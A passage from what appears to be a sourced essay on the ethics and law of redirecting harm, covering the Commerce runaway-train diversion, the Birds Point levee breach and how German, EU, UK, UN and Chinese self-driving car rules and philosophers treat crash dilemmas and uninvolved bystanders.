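The investigators blamed the accident on the crews' failure to secure the cars and on Union Pacific's failure to enforce its own rules. They did not list the diversion as a cause. Afterwards, the company fitted devices to stop cars from rolling out of such sidings, gave dispatchers charts of the gradients, and required them to alert emergency services promptly. These measures are sensible, but they include no guidance for dispatchers on whom to endanger when every route is occupied.

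Under a strict ban on redirecting harm, the dispatcher would have had to leave the cars heading for what he thought was a nearby passenger train. It is hard to believe that he should have. Union Pacific's own crews had set the cars rolling, which puts the company in the position of Foot's driver. But the dilemma arose partly from bad information, because the commuter train was actually about 13 miles away. Even at 95 miles an hour, the cars would have needed about eight minutes to reach it, possibly long enough to move or empty the train.

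### The Birds Point levee

The Birds Point–New Madrid Floodway is about 130,000 acres of Missouri farmland beside the Mississippi. In 1928 Congress authorised its use as an emergency outlet for the river, partly to save the city of Cairo, Illinois. The government bought permanent rights to flood most of the land, according to Midpage's summary of *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States*, the landowners' later lawsuit. A district judge permanently barred the army from breaching the levee, but an appeals court lifted the injunction in 1984 in *Story v. Marsh*.

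In the spring of 2011 the river rose again, and Missouri went to court to stop the Army Corps of Engineers from using the floodway. A district judge heard witnesses and refused to block the Corps. The federal appeals court also refused on 30 April, according to the Illinois Attorney General's (2011) filing opposing Missouri's last application to the Supreme Court. A Supreme Court justice denied that application on 1 May (Bricketto, 2011, *Supreme Court Denies Mo. Flood Control Injunction*).

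The order to blow the levee had to come from Major General Michael Walsh, president of the Mississippi River Commission. He reviewed the decision daily, looking at the gauge at Cairo, the weather forecast and how fast the river was rising, according to the Southeast Missourian's *If word comes, Corps of Engineers ready to blow levee*. On 2 May the gauge reached 61 feet, and forecasters expected the river to rise at least two more feet. Engineers set off the explosives at 10:03 that night, and the river at Cairo fell by nearly half a foot in the first hour, according to the USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*.

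Some critics thought Walsh had waited too long. ProPublica's *How the Army Corps' Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* describes Cairo as an impoverished, majority-Black city of 2,800 people, and attributes millions of dollars in avoidable damage to several days of delay. The Corps calculated that its flood defences had prevented $234 billion of damage that year, compared with the $2.8 billion the flood caused, according to KRCU's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013). But those figures cover the whole river system, so they don't measure the effect of this one breach.

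Birds Point looks like the Model Penal Code's example, but it involved a much smaller risk to life. People had left the floodway before the explosion, and the authorities had also ordered Cairo's residents to leave. The breach mainly damaged farms to prevent damage to a city. Someone could think the breach was plainly right and still oppose drowning a farm family to save a town.

The landowners sued for compensation, saying that the flood had ruined crops, equipment and infrastructure, and had left sand and gravel that made their land flood even in light rain, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2017). The court first dismissed their claims, then reinstated them after the Supreme Court held in another case that even temporary flooding could amount to taking property. In 2017 the lower court found that it had too little evidence to decide for either side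 without a trial.

The dispute depended partly on the baseline for measuring harm. According to Midpage, the landowners had to show that they had suffered more flooding than they would have without any of the federal works on the river. The government could then defend itself by proving that those works had done their land more good than harm. The breach flooded land that an intact levee would have protected, but it might have left some owners no worse off than if the government had never built anything on the Mississippi.

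Landowners near Houston had more success in court. When the Corps planned two dams there, it decided not to buy all the land that a very large storm would flood, because it expected to save more in interest than it would lose in damage. It recognised that it would one day have to flood that land to protect the area downstream. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey brought about 31 inches of rain in four days, and water from the reservoirs spread onto private property. The Federal Circuit held in *Ablan v. United States* (2025) that the government had taken the owners' property, and it rejected the government's defence of necessity. The court could reach this result without finding that it was wrong to protect downtown Houston, because a government can be justified in flooding somebody's house and still have to pay for it. The owners therefore fared better than Mouse did when he sued over his box in 1608.

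### The exception for war

Britain was at war when its officials tried to redirect the V-1s, and the law of war allows some civilian deaths that peacetime law would not. The main modern statement of that law is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 51 forbids attacks aimed at civilians, as well as attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An air force may therefore bomb an ammunition depot knowing that people nearby will probably die, if destroying the depot brings a large enough military advantage.

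Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian losses, and to give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. That last requirement resembles the minimising rule, but the main test differs because a commander weighs deaths against military advantage and need not show that the attack will save more people than it kills.

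These rules apply only in armed conflict and presuppose a military objective, and there is none when a car's brakes fail. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in an emergency but not the right to life, "except in respect of deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". That exception would be unnecessary if states could already kill bystanders in peacetime whenever doing so would save more people. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice also held that the right to life continues in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary.

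One reason for the exception is that a country could hardly defend itself without it. Burri makes the moral version of this point, arguing that no defensive war would be justified if nobody could ever risk grave harm to innocent outsiders to stop an aggressor. But the law of war would not have settled the ministers' question even if the Protocol had existed in 1944. It limits what an attacker may do to civilians, but it contains much less about how a government may distribute an enemy's bombs among its own people, and it permits misinformation as a ruse.

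Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that the same moral principles govern killing in war and outside it, so soldiers fighting for an unjust cause cannot normally justify civilian deaths by the military advantage they gain. Robert Holmes goes further in *On War and Morality* (1989), arguing that modern war is wrong because it inevitably kills innocent people. Michael Walzer accepts an exception for war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), but thinks soldiers should take extra risks to reduce the danger to civilians.

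McMahan's view could help either side in the debate about machines. If the same principles apply in war and peacetime, and some foreseen civilian deaths are justified in a just war, then such deaths might sometimes be justified in a peacetime emergency too. A supporter of the ban who accepts his view must either deny that those wartime deaths are justified or explain why stopping an aggressor is different from stopping a runaway train.

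### Warning, payment and authority

| | V-1 deception | Commerce | Birds Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None of the diversion, which was secret | None to residents | Days of public notice, and evacuation |
| Compensation | The general scheme for war damage | A promise to repay the cost of aid | Flooding rights bought beforehand; further claims disputed |
| Who decided | Officials, after ministers had refused the full plan | A company's chief dispatcher | A general acting under a statute, after courts refused to stop him |
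| What was at risk | Lives and homes | Lives and homes | Mainly property |

Birds Point is by far the easiest to defend. Congress had chosen the land decades earlier, the government had paid for the right to flood most of it, and judges heard Missouri's objections before the explosion. But the authorities could do this because they knew which land would flood and had time to evacuate it. A pedestrian has at most a second's warning when a car swerves toward her, and nobody could have paid her beforehand for the right to hit her.

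No machine decided alone in any of these cases. A controller that opened floodgates automatically could have the same safeguards as Birds Point, if a legislature had approved the plan and people had confirmed that the floodway was empty. A ban on redirecting harm should not stop a controller with those safeguards. The ban therefore needs to distinguish danger to people from damage to property, and leave property damage to rules on compensation.

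A more practical reason to involve machines is that they can inform dispatchers quickly. In Commerce, a computer could have told the dispatchers at once that the track ran downhill, how many cars were loose and where the commuter train was. Knowing this, they might have let the engineer chase the cars, or warned the neighbourhood. This is a reason to give dispatchers better software, but it doesn't settle whether the software should ever set the switch itself.

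Requiring a person to approve every diversion also has a drawback. Walsh's critics thought his caution had damaged Cairo. In Montclair, the Los Angeles Times reported, the crews lost their best chance of catching the cars while they waited for permission to chase them.

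## What do existing rules for self-driving cars say?

A self-driving car can't wait for human approval before it swerves, so regulators have to judge its behaviour before it goes on the road. Germany was the first country to legislate on unavoidable collisions. Its transport minister first appointed a commission, which began meeting in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic bishop and the president of a motoring club. In June 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules, and one sentence in the ninth comes very close to a ban on redirecting harm.

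### Rules 8 and 9

The Ethics Commission mainly wanted to prevent dilemmas. It recommended that cars drive defensively, and suggested limiting them to traffic they could handle. When a collision was unavoidable, rule 7 required the car to damage property or hit an animal if this would prevent injury to a person.

Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The members thought that nobody could standardise these choices or program them in a way that was "ethically unquestionable", because they depend on the particular situation, including how the people in danger behave. They added that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be to blame, which is how many German scholars see Welzel's railwayman. A court reaches that verdict afterwards by looking at the special circumstances, and the members doubted that anyone could readily turn such verdicts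 into general instructions in advance.

Rule 9 nevertheless contains four general instructions:

- a car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution;
- nobody may offset victims against one another;
- general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable";
- parties "involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

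The last instruction protects a pedestrian on the pavement but not a motorist the car would otherwise have missed, because the motorist takes part in the activity that produces the danger. The word "sacrifice" also seems to cover less than the ban does. Exposing a pedestrian to a one-in-fifty chance of injury might count as bringing her into danger, but few people would call it sacrificing her.

It is less clear whether the sentence covers a car that hits one pedestrian to spare two others. The parties who generate mobility risks are presumably the people who make, own and ride in cars, and they gain nothing when the car does this. The commission's members may have been thinking mainly of a car that kills a pedestrian to save its own passengers. If so, the case of the two people ahead and the one on the pavement falls under the second instruction, on offsetting victims. The commission's explanation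 of that instruction is the most confusing part of its report.

### Offsetting lives

Section 1.6 of the report starts from the judgment on hijacked aircraft, which the Ethics Commission acknowledged was controversial but thought lawmakers should follow. The Commission then argued that cars are different because a programmer does not know who will be hit. Programming cars to minimise the number of victims could therefore be compatible with human dignity if it reduced every road user's risk equally, as compulsory vaccination is meant to do.

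In the next paragraph, however, the members refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They classed any killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as wrong "without exception", and said that nobody has a duty to die for others, even if there is no other way to save them. They thought a different answer might be right when several lives are "already imminently threatened", since it then seemed reasonable to choose whatever would kill the fewest people. But they could not agree on this and asked for further study.

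The first two of these paragraphs are hard to reconcile. Software that minimises the number of victims will sometimes do so by hitting one person instead of two, so anyone who approves the software has approved that collision, even without knowing whom it will kill. The commission tried to soften the conflict by comparing such software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable step to reduce the risk. The comparison fails because the airbag has malfunctioned, whereas a car that swerves toward one pedestrian to spare two is doing what its designers intended.

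A more promising reading is that a car may reduce injuries among people who are already in danger but may not endanger an outsider. This is roughly Hübner and White's scheme, and it would explain why the members left open an exception for people who are already threatened. But it requires offsetting lives within the endangered group, which the members failed to agree on.

Their wording also leaves unclear how broad the exception is. It clearly covers a car that steers within its lane to hit only one of three people already in its path. But several lives are also threatened when two people are in the road and a third is on the pavement, and saving as many as possible would mean hitting the third. If the exception covers that case too, non-involved parties have little protection. The narrower reading is more plausible because it leaves rule 9 with a purpose, but the text does not rule out the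 wider one.

### The passengers

The report also describes a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. The car can go over the cliff, killing its driver, or head toward the children. Section 1.7 rejects a duty to choose the cliff. The Ethics Commission thought that requiring someone to give up his life for others merely because he was using a car was incompatible with individual dignity. The occupants' safety therefore does not automatically rank below that of innocent people outside. The section also repeats that people involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not.

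Both principles apply in the hillside case, where they seem to conflict. One could reconcile them by distinguishing sacrificing the children from declining to save them. The car would then be allowed to stay on the road rather than drive off the cliff, but not to steer into a child to escape a falling rock. This works if the car is like Thomson's bystander. But if it is like Foot's driver, it kills the children by staying on the road, so the distinction doesn't help the passenger.

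### What became law

Germany's parliament used the commission's report as the basis for its Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021. Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act now requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. The system must meet three conditions:

- its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm;
- if it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority;
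- if it cannot avoid harming one person or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

Parliament left out both the prohibition on offsetting victims and the sentence about non-involved parties, and it did not tell manufacturers to save the greater number. Group size is not a personal characteristic, and standing on a pavement presumably isn't one either, so a manufacturer may take account of both. It could program a car with failed brakes to hit the smaller group or to stay in its lane, or it could write no special rule and accept whatever the ordinary driving software does.

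A government ordinance of June 2022 covers collisions in which a self-driving car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people in traffic or uninvolved third parties. The car must not rank the protection of those people below that of its occupants. The ordinance responds to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first.

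This is much weaker than the commission's sentence. Suppose a car with two passengers can either hit a concrete wall, killing both, or hit a pedestrian, killing her. The manufacturer is not allowed to favour the passengers on the grounds that they are its customers. But a planner that counted all three lives equally would still hit the pedestrian, and the manufacturer could say it had not ranked her below anybody. Rule 9 would forbid the same manoeuvre. The ordinance also gives uninvolved third parties the same protection as other motorists, so mentioning them separately makes little difference.

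The European Union has similar rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the driving system to give the highest priority to human life. In an emergency, the system must brake or swerve to prevent any collision that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and it must minimise the danger to its passengers and to other people on the road. When some risk to life is unavoidable, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also must not rank human life outside the vehicle below life inside it. Manufacturers should also take account of road users' vulnerability. The regulation has no separate protection for uninvolved people.

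For now, these rules apply to relatively few vehicles. They cover cars that drive in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers can generally register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type in the EU per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, starting with automated parking. Cars may travel at up to 30 kilometres an hour while parking themselves. The regulation added technical requirements for parking and revised some definitions, but did not change the clauses on unavoidable risks to life.

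### Two people ahead, one on the pavement

Applied to the car with failed brakes, the four texts give these results:

| Text | Swerving toward the one | Holding course toward the two |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's rule 9 | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e(2) | Allowed | Allowed |
| German ordinance of 2022 | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Allowed, possibly required | Allowed, unless minimising risk means adding up deaths |

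The answer in the first row is "probably" because the two people in the road may be pedestrians too. If so, they take no part in motor traffic either, and rule 9 forbids the swerve only if holding course does not count as sacrificing them. The ordinance does not affect this case because its clause applies only when the occupants' lives are at risk, and the passengers survive either way.

The result under the EU regulation depends on what it means to minimise risks to several people at once. If the manufacturer adds the risks together, swerving is better because it halves the expected deaths. A manufacturer that prefers to hold course can argue that swerving greatly increases the risk to one road user, and that the regulation contains no formula for weighing this against the benefit to the other two. The clause on vulnerability favours neither option if all three are on foot, but it counts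 against swerving if the two ahead are in a car.

Other parts of the regulation apply because the brakes have failed. The European Commission requires a car with a serious fault to slow to a stop in the safest possible place, given the surrounding traffic and whatever braking and steering it still has. It also requires cars to obey traffic rules, which normally keep them off the pavement, though it expects them to steer away from danger in emergencies. These instructions are sensible for a car that can still stop in time, but they offer little guidance when the car cannot avoid hitting somebody.

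Vehicle approval does not protect a manufacturer from criminal law either. Most German lawyers would reject necessity as a justification for the swerve, and section 1e(2) contains no exemption from the Criminal Code. Even if a company got approval for a car that swerves toward the pedestrian, its engineers could face prosecution if the car killed her. A cautious company would probably program the car to stay in its lane, so German manufacturers may end up following something like the ban, although parliament chose not to enact it.

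### Should the law leave the choice open?

Critics of the German Act object that somebody has to choose, and that if parliament does not, private companies will. Companies have little reason to discuss the subject, since few customers want to hear whom their car would hit. These critics think legislators should set such life-and-death rules, because the state has a duty to protect life. They argue that leaving cars to hold their course abandons the larger group, and that choosing at random would lead to more deaths over time than always protecting the larger group. They also point out that cars need much more precise instructions than people do, and that a general duty to "reduce harm" is compatible with many different programs.

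The objection is persuasive about who should decide, but protecting the larger group needs a separate argument, because a parliament could just as well take the decision away from companies by enacting the ban.

The Ethics Commission gives the fullest defence of leaving the choice open. On the hillside road, a human driver can choose whether to accept his own death. If a programmer makes that choice beforehand, then even a morally correct choice is someone else's, and people no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death. If the state prescribes the program, it paternalistically imposes its own view of the correct choice.

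This is a serious argument against forcing a passenger to die. It is much weaker for a pedestrian on the pavement, who has no say in the decision whether a driver, a programmer or a parliament makes it. If the law doesn't settle the question, the programmer who writes the software still decides rather than the driver, unless owners can set their cars' behaviour themselves. It is hard to see why an owner's autonomy should include deciding which pedestrian to hit.

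The commission also argued that real situations vary too much for general rules. It applied this argument even to its own rule 7, which favors hitting property over hitting a person. The property might be a road tanker that spills its oil, or equipment that supplies electricity to a whole city. The commission adopted the rule anyway, because it was technically feasible and had the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases. By the same reasoning, it could have supported a general rule about pedestrians without resolving every exception.

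Almost everybody puts people before property, but the members disagreed about offsetting lives, which is an understandable reason for a parliament to wait. Rule 8 suggested that an independent public agency should systematically study accidents involving automated vehicles. Its findings could improve any later law, since they might show how often such dilemmas occur and how accurately cars predict injuries, but they could not show whether it is right to hit one person to save two.

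A group of experts appointed by the European Commission also declined to settle the question in September 2020. The group thought it might be difficult for a car to switch from its ordinary method of minimising risk to a special program for dilemmas, and it called for the public to help decide what cars should do. That difficulty is a good reason not to write a separate program. But an ordinary planner that compares risks will also produce some result in a dilemma, and a regulator can still ask whether that result is acceptable.

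### Britain's draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires British ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may go on the road. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, contains a draft with ten principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government plans to have further regulations under the Act ready by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

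The sixth principle is the most relevant. Cars should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". When a safety risk occurs, they should seek to minimise the potential for harm. Taken alone, this last requirement favours swerving toward the one pedestrian. The limit on disproportionate risk may not protect her, because the UK government is concerned with groups such as cyclists and pedestrians, and a rule can protect pedestrians as a group without protecting each one.

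The consultation paper cites a study by Waymo, which operates driverless cars in the United States, of 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A fleet with that record would make pedestrians much safer as a group, whether its cars very occasionally mounted the pavement to spare two people in the road or never did so. A standard that compares overall crash rates will therefore hardly ever distinguish a rule that minimises total harm from a ban on redirecting harm onto bystanders.

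The draft's general standard is that of "careful and competent human drivers". In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The UK government rejected a numerical target, partly because there would be too little driving in Britain to measure it, and focused instead on behaviour that officials can test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Such a driver will seldom face a dilemma, but two excellent drivers whose brakes have failed might still disagree about whether to mount the pavement.

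### The UN regulation, China and the United States

International rules now include the same standard. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. The UK government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

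Regulation No. 185, as it is now known, relies less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describe a greater emphasis on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. An approval authority can therefore ask how a car behaves when every option endangers somebody, but the general standard does not specify which answer to accept. One manufacturer could argue that swerving toward one person creates less risk overall, while another could argue that a risk to someone who was safe is unreasonable.

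China has adopted a similar benchmark. Its voluntary standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), called for "reasonable control strategies" when a collision was unavoidable. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, report that a binding standard has replaced it. The new standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* says the standard's general test requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human driver, without unreasonable risk to other road users. Like its UN equivalent, that test is compatible with both a rule that minimises harm and a ban on redirecting it.

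In the United States, neither federal nor state law dealt with these dilemmas as of 2023. Arizona's 2021 law, for example, requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces the risk of a crash, if its driving system fails. It does not specify whom the car may endanger in doing so. The UN forum also prepared a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States that use a different approval system. An American delegate said in January 2026 that her government intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The law firm Sidley (2026) explains that such a regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making.

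In November 2026 the United States, China, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia jointly proposed a second phase of international work on the rules, which could amend both UN texts, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A government that wanted a common rule on redirecting harm could propose one during that phase, but it would first have to decide whom the rule should protect.

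## Who counts as uninvolved?

A ban on redirecting harm onto uninvolved third parties needs a clear definition of "uninvolved". Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that ethical guidance has to be turned into specific system requirements before engineers can build it into a car. Hübner and White think any adequate rule for crashes must distinguish involved people from uninvolved ones, but they offer two definitions and do not choose between them.

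Under Hübner and White's causal definition, people who would be unharmed if the car did nothing are uninvolved. They connect this with Foot's view that the duty not to injure outranks the duty to help. Under the contextual definition, people are uninvolved if they can legitimately expect to be safe where they are, have not joined in traffic and do not benefit from self-driving cars. This definition draws on Thomson's early theory of claims.

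Suppose a car's brakes fail on a busy street. If the car stays on course, it will hit a jaywalker, and its passenger will survive. Everyone else in this table is near the car but out of its path.

| Person | Causal definition | Contextual definition |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the pavement | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Driver in the next lane | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Cyclist in a cycle lane | Uninvolved | Unclear: has joined traffic, but adds little danger and gains nothing from self-driving cars |
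| Jaywalker in the car's path | Involved | Probably involved: has entered the road and should know its dangers |
| Passenger in the failing car | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Road worker behind cones | Uninvolved | Unclear: accepts some danger for pay, but relies on drivers to respect the cones |
| Café customer | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |

Under the causal definition, the ban protects everyone here except the jaywalker, so the car may steer only into empty space. The contextual definition would also let the car steer toward the driver in the next lane, whose airbags might save her.

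The causal definition gives the passenger surprisingly strong protection. If the car could spare the jaywalker by crashing into a wall and injuring its passenger, a literal ban would forbid the crash, because the passenger would otherwise be unhurt. She is hardly a third party to her own car's crash, so a sensible ban would have to explicitly exclude the people on board from its protection.

Under the causal definition, a person's status also depends on where the car happens to be heading. If the brakes fail while the car is heading for the café, the customers become involved, and the ban protects a passing motorist instead. Under the contextual definition, the customers remain uninvolved wherever the car is going. That seems closer to what people usually mean by a bystander, but a person can meet some parts of the definition and not others. A child in the back seat never chose to join the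 traffic, and a pedestrian may be walking home to meet a delivery from a self-driving van.

### The driver in the next lane

The two definitions conflict most seriously over other motorists. Suppose a car with failed brakes is heading for two people on a marked crossing and can miss them only by hitting a lone driver in the next lane. The causal ban requires the car to hold its course, which protects the driver but lets the car hit two pedestrians who have no part in motor traffic. The contextual ban allows the car to hit the driver instead.

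One can argue that the driver, not the pedestrian, counts as involved, because she chose to bring a heavy machine onto the road, benefits from a system of transport that endangers pedestrians, and knows that crashes happen. The German ethics commission seems to have reasoned this way when it gave special protection only to "non-involved parties".

But accepting the ordinary risk that somebody will lose control of a car is not the same as agreeing to be its target, and the same was true of the risks Thomson's track workers accepted. Fairness supports the contextual definition better than consent does, because people who benefit from motor traffic should bear its dangers before people who do not. This gives the car a reason to hit the driver rather than a pedestrian, but no reason to hit her to save the occupants of another car, who benefit just as she does.

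Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, bases the driver's protection on where people are. On this view, people are in a "safe space" unless they are somewhere they should not be, and a car must not swerve into a safe space if that would endanger anyone there. A driver in her own lane is in a safe space, as is a cyclist in a cycle lane and, presumably, a road worker behind cones.

Lawlor imagines seven adults waiting to cross a road. One correctly judges that she has time and reaches the far side of the road, which is clear of traffic. Five others follow too late and end up in front of a car, while the seventh stays on the pavement. The car could swerve either way and hit one person instead of five. Many people would immediately rule out swerving onto the pavement but hesitate about swerving toward the woman who crossed first. Lawlor thinks the car should not swerve toward her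 either, because the five would then have got her killed by misjudging the traffic.

This test is easier to apply than the contextual definition, but it depends on local traffic law, and Lawlor accepts that the answers may differ between countries. It does not distinguish between the people in the case with the marked crossing, because all three are entitled to be where they are. Lawlor would still tell the car not to swerve, arguing that safe spaces limit what a car may do but do not oblige it to keep everyone in them safe. This argument again raises the doubt about whether a car with failed brakes merely allows the deaths ahead of it.

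### Responsibility for the risk

Neither of Hübner and White's definitions directly depends on who caused the emergency. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that this can matter more than the number of people in danger. In one example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot stop in time. She can hit the students or steer onto the footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer toward Sven, because the students' recklessness created the danger.

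Kauppinen compares them with three marathon runners who follow misleading signs off the closed route and jump over a barrier into traffic. The runners also force a driver to choose between hitting the three of them and hitting one pedestrian, but they could not have known they would. He thinks the driver should steer toward the pedestrian in this case, because nobody is responsible for the danger and so she should minimise the harm.

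Kauppinen holds that people are responsible for a risky situation if they acted voluntarily, were in a position to know that they might create it, and could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice. They are then liable to bear the risk, meaning they have lost their right not to be harmed in this way. Kauppinen adapts this idea from McMahan's work on self-defence. He does not think these people deserve to be hurt, but somebody has to bear the risk, and he thinks it fairer that it fall on those whose choices created it than on someone who was merely unlucky.

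Kauppinen's view often conflicts with the ban. If two people push a third in front of a car, Kauppinen would have the driver steer toward the pushers. If the pushers are standing on the pavement, the ban would protect them under either of Hübner and White's definitions. If a car's brakes fail as it heads for two people crossing lawfully, they are no more responsible than a lone pedestrian on the pavement. Kauppinen's view then favours swerving toward the lone pedestrian, unless the car can shift the danger to its own user.

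In Kauppinen's example, Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained, but freak circumstances send it off the road toward Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen argues that its programmers should by default direct more of the risk to Jerry because he chose to travel by car, knowing that this might endanger others. But Jerry was careful, so his liability is low, and ideally the two would share the harm. Kauppinen suggests approximating this with a random choice that has perhaps a four-in-five chance of risking Jerry's life and a one-in-five chance of risking Janey's.

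The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had argued that someone like Jerry did only what other users of self-driving cars do, and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can clear Jerry of blame without making it fair for Janey to bear the risk. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since one of them must bear the risk and only Jerry chose an activity likely to create it. Lawlor nevertheless treats a lawfully driven car as a safe space for its passengers, and thinks it should not drive off a cliff to save five pedestrians who have run into the road. Kauppinen could agree with Lawlor about those pedestrians if they were reckless, but the two disagree about Janey, who has done nothing wrong.

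### The duty of care

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule that requires much less judgment about people. The paper came out of a collaboration between Ford and the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes. It starts from American law, under which drivers owe a duty of care to everyone else on the road. Under the proposed rule, a car may not breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another.

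The car's planner keeps a minimum distance from other road users, called the duty of care envelope. The distance can depend on speed, the road surface and whether the other party is a vehicle or a pedestrian. Anyone who breaches the envelope, or whom the planner expects to breach it, becomes the "imminent hazard". The car must try to avoid hitting that person and may break traffic rules if that is the only way, but it must not bring anyone else inside the envelope.

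Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of the car on a two-lane road. If the other lane is empty, the car may cross the double yellow line to avoid him, as long as it can obey the traffic code again by the end of the manoeuvre. If another vehicle is coming the other way, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit him.

Gerdes says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that if someone turns in front of a self-driving car or runs a red light, the car should try to resolve the conflict "with the person who created it". He asks why it would be acceptable to avoid a bicycle by swerving into another car that was obeying the law. This approach protects a driver in the next lane as firmly as a pedestrian on the pavement.

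However, the explanation does not cover every case the rule applies to. D'Amato and colleagues accept that an imminent hazard can also result from a natural event or a failure of the automated car itself. If the brakes fail and the car heads for two people on a crossing, they become the imminent hazard although they have breached no duty to anyone. The rule still bars the car from swerving toward the pavement. Gerdes expects the public to understand that people who follow the rules "have nothing to fear from automated vehicles", but the two people on the crossing could be hit despite following the rules.

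The rule therefore depends on who is already in conflict with the car, not on who is at fault. It amounts to Hübner and White's causal definition with a safety margin, and it needs the same moral defence. D'Amato and colleagues cite Thomson's 1985 paper for the principle that rights come before total outcomes, but in that paper she says the bystander may turn the trolley.

The rule can also lead to worse outcomes. It treats any collision as harm, however minor, so a car may not scrape the side of a bus to avoid killing a pedestrian. Nor may it pass too close to a cyclist, even without touching her. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that too large an envelope could rule out useful evasive manoeuvres. Gerdes, in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, says that translating the duty into engineering terms leaves developers some freedom. One manufacturer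 might therefore let its cars pass a cyclist at a distance that another would forbid.

### Judging fault in a second

Kauppinen concedes that his test is too hard for present or near-future cars. Ricky realises what is going on from the students' appearance and the time of year, but Kauppinen thinks a car would need "sophisticated mind-reading capabilities" to make such judgments. Better image recognition might let it notice a race number on a runner's shirt, but would not reveal that a man is running from an attacker who is out of sight. Lawlor imagines an exceptional gust of wind blowing two pedestrians into the road, and doubts that a car could distinguish them from people who had stepped out voluntarily.

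Kauppinen suggests putting human drivers in control where many other people are around and such judgments matter, though he admits that this would probably cause more accidents overall. That seems a serious drawback when the benefit is a fairer distribution of harm in a few rare emergencies. He also considers accepting some unfair outcomes in return for safer roads, which is more attractive if such emergencies are as rare as engineers expect.

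Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to estimate responsibility without guessing what anyone was thinking. Their planner calculates the area that each road user can physically reach without breaking traffic rules. If a road user could collide with the car only by leaving their area, the planner assigns them some responsibility for the collision. It also assigns motor vehicles a small share by default, depending on their mass, because they bring more danger to the road than cyclists or pedestrians do.

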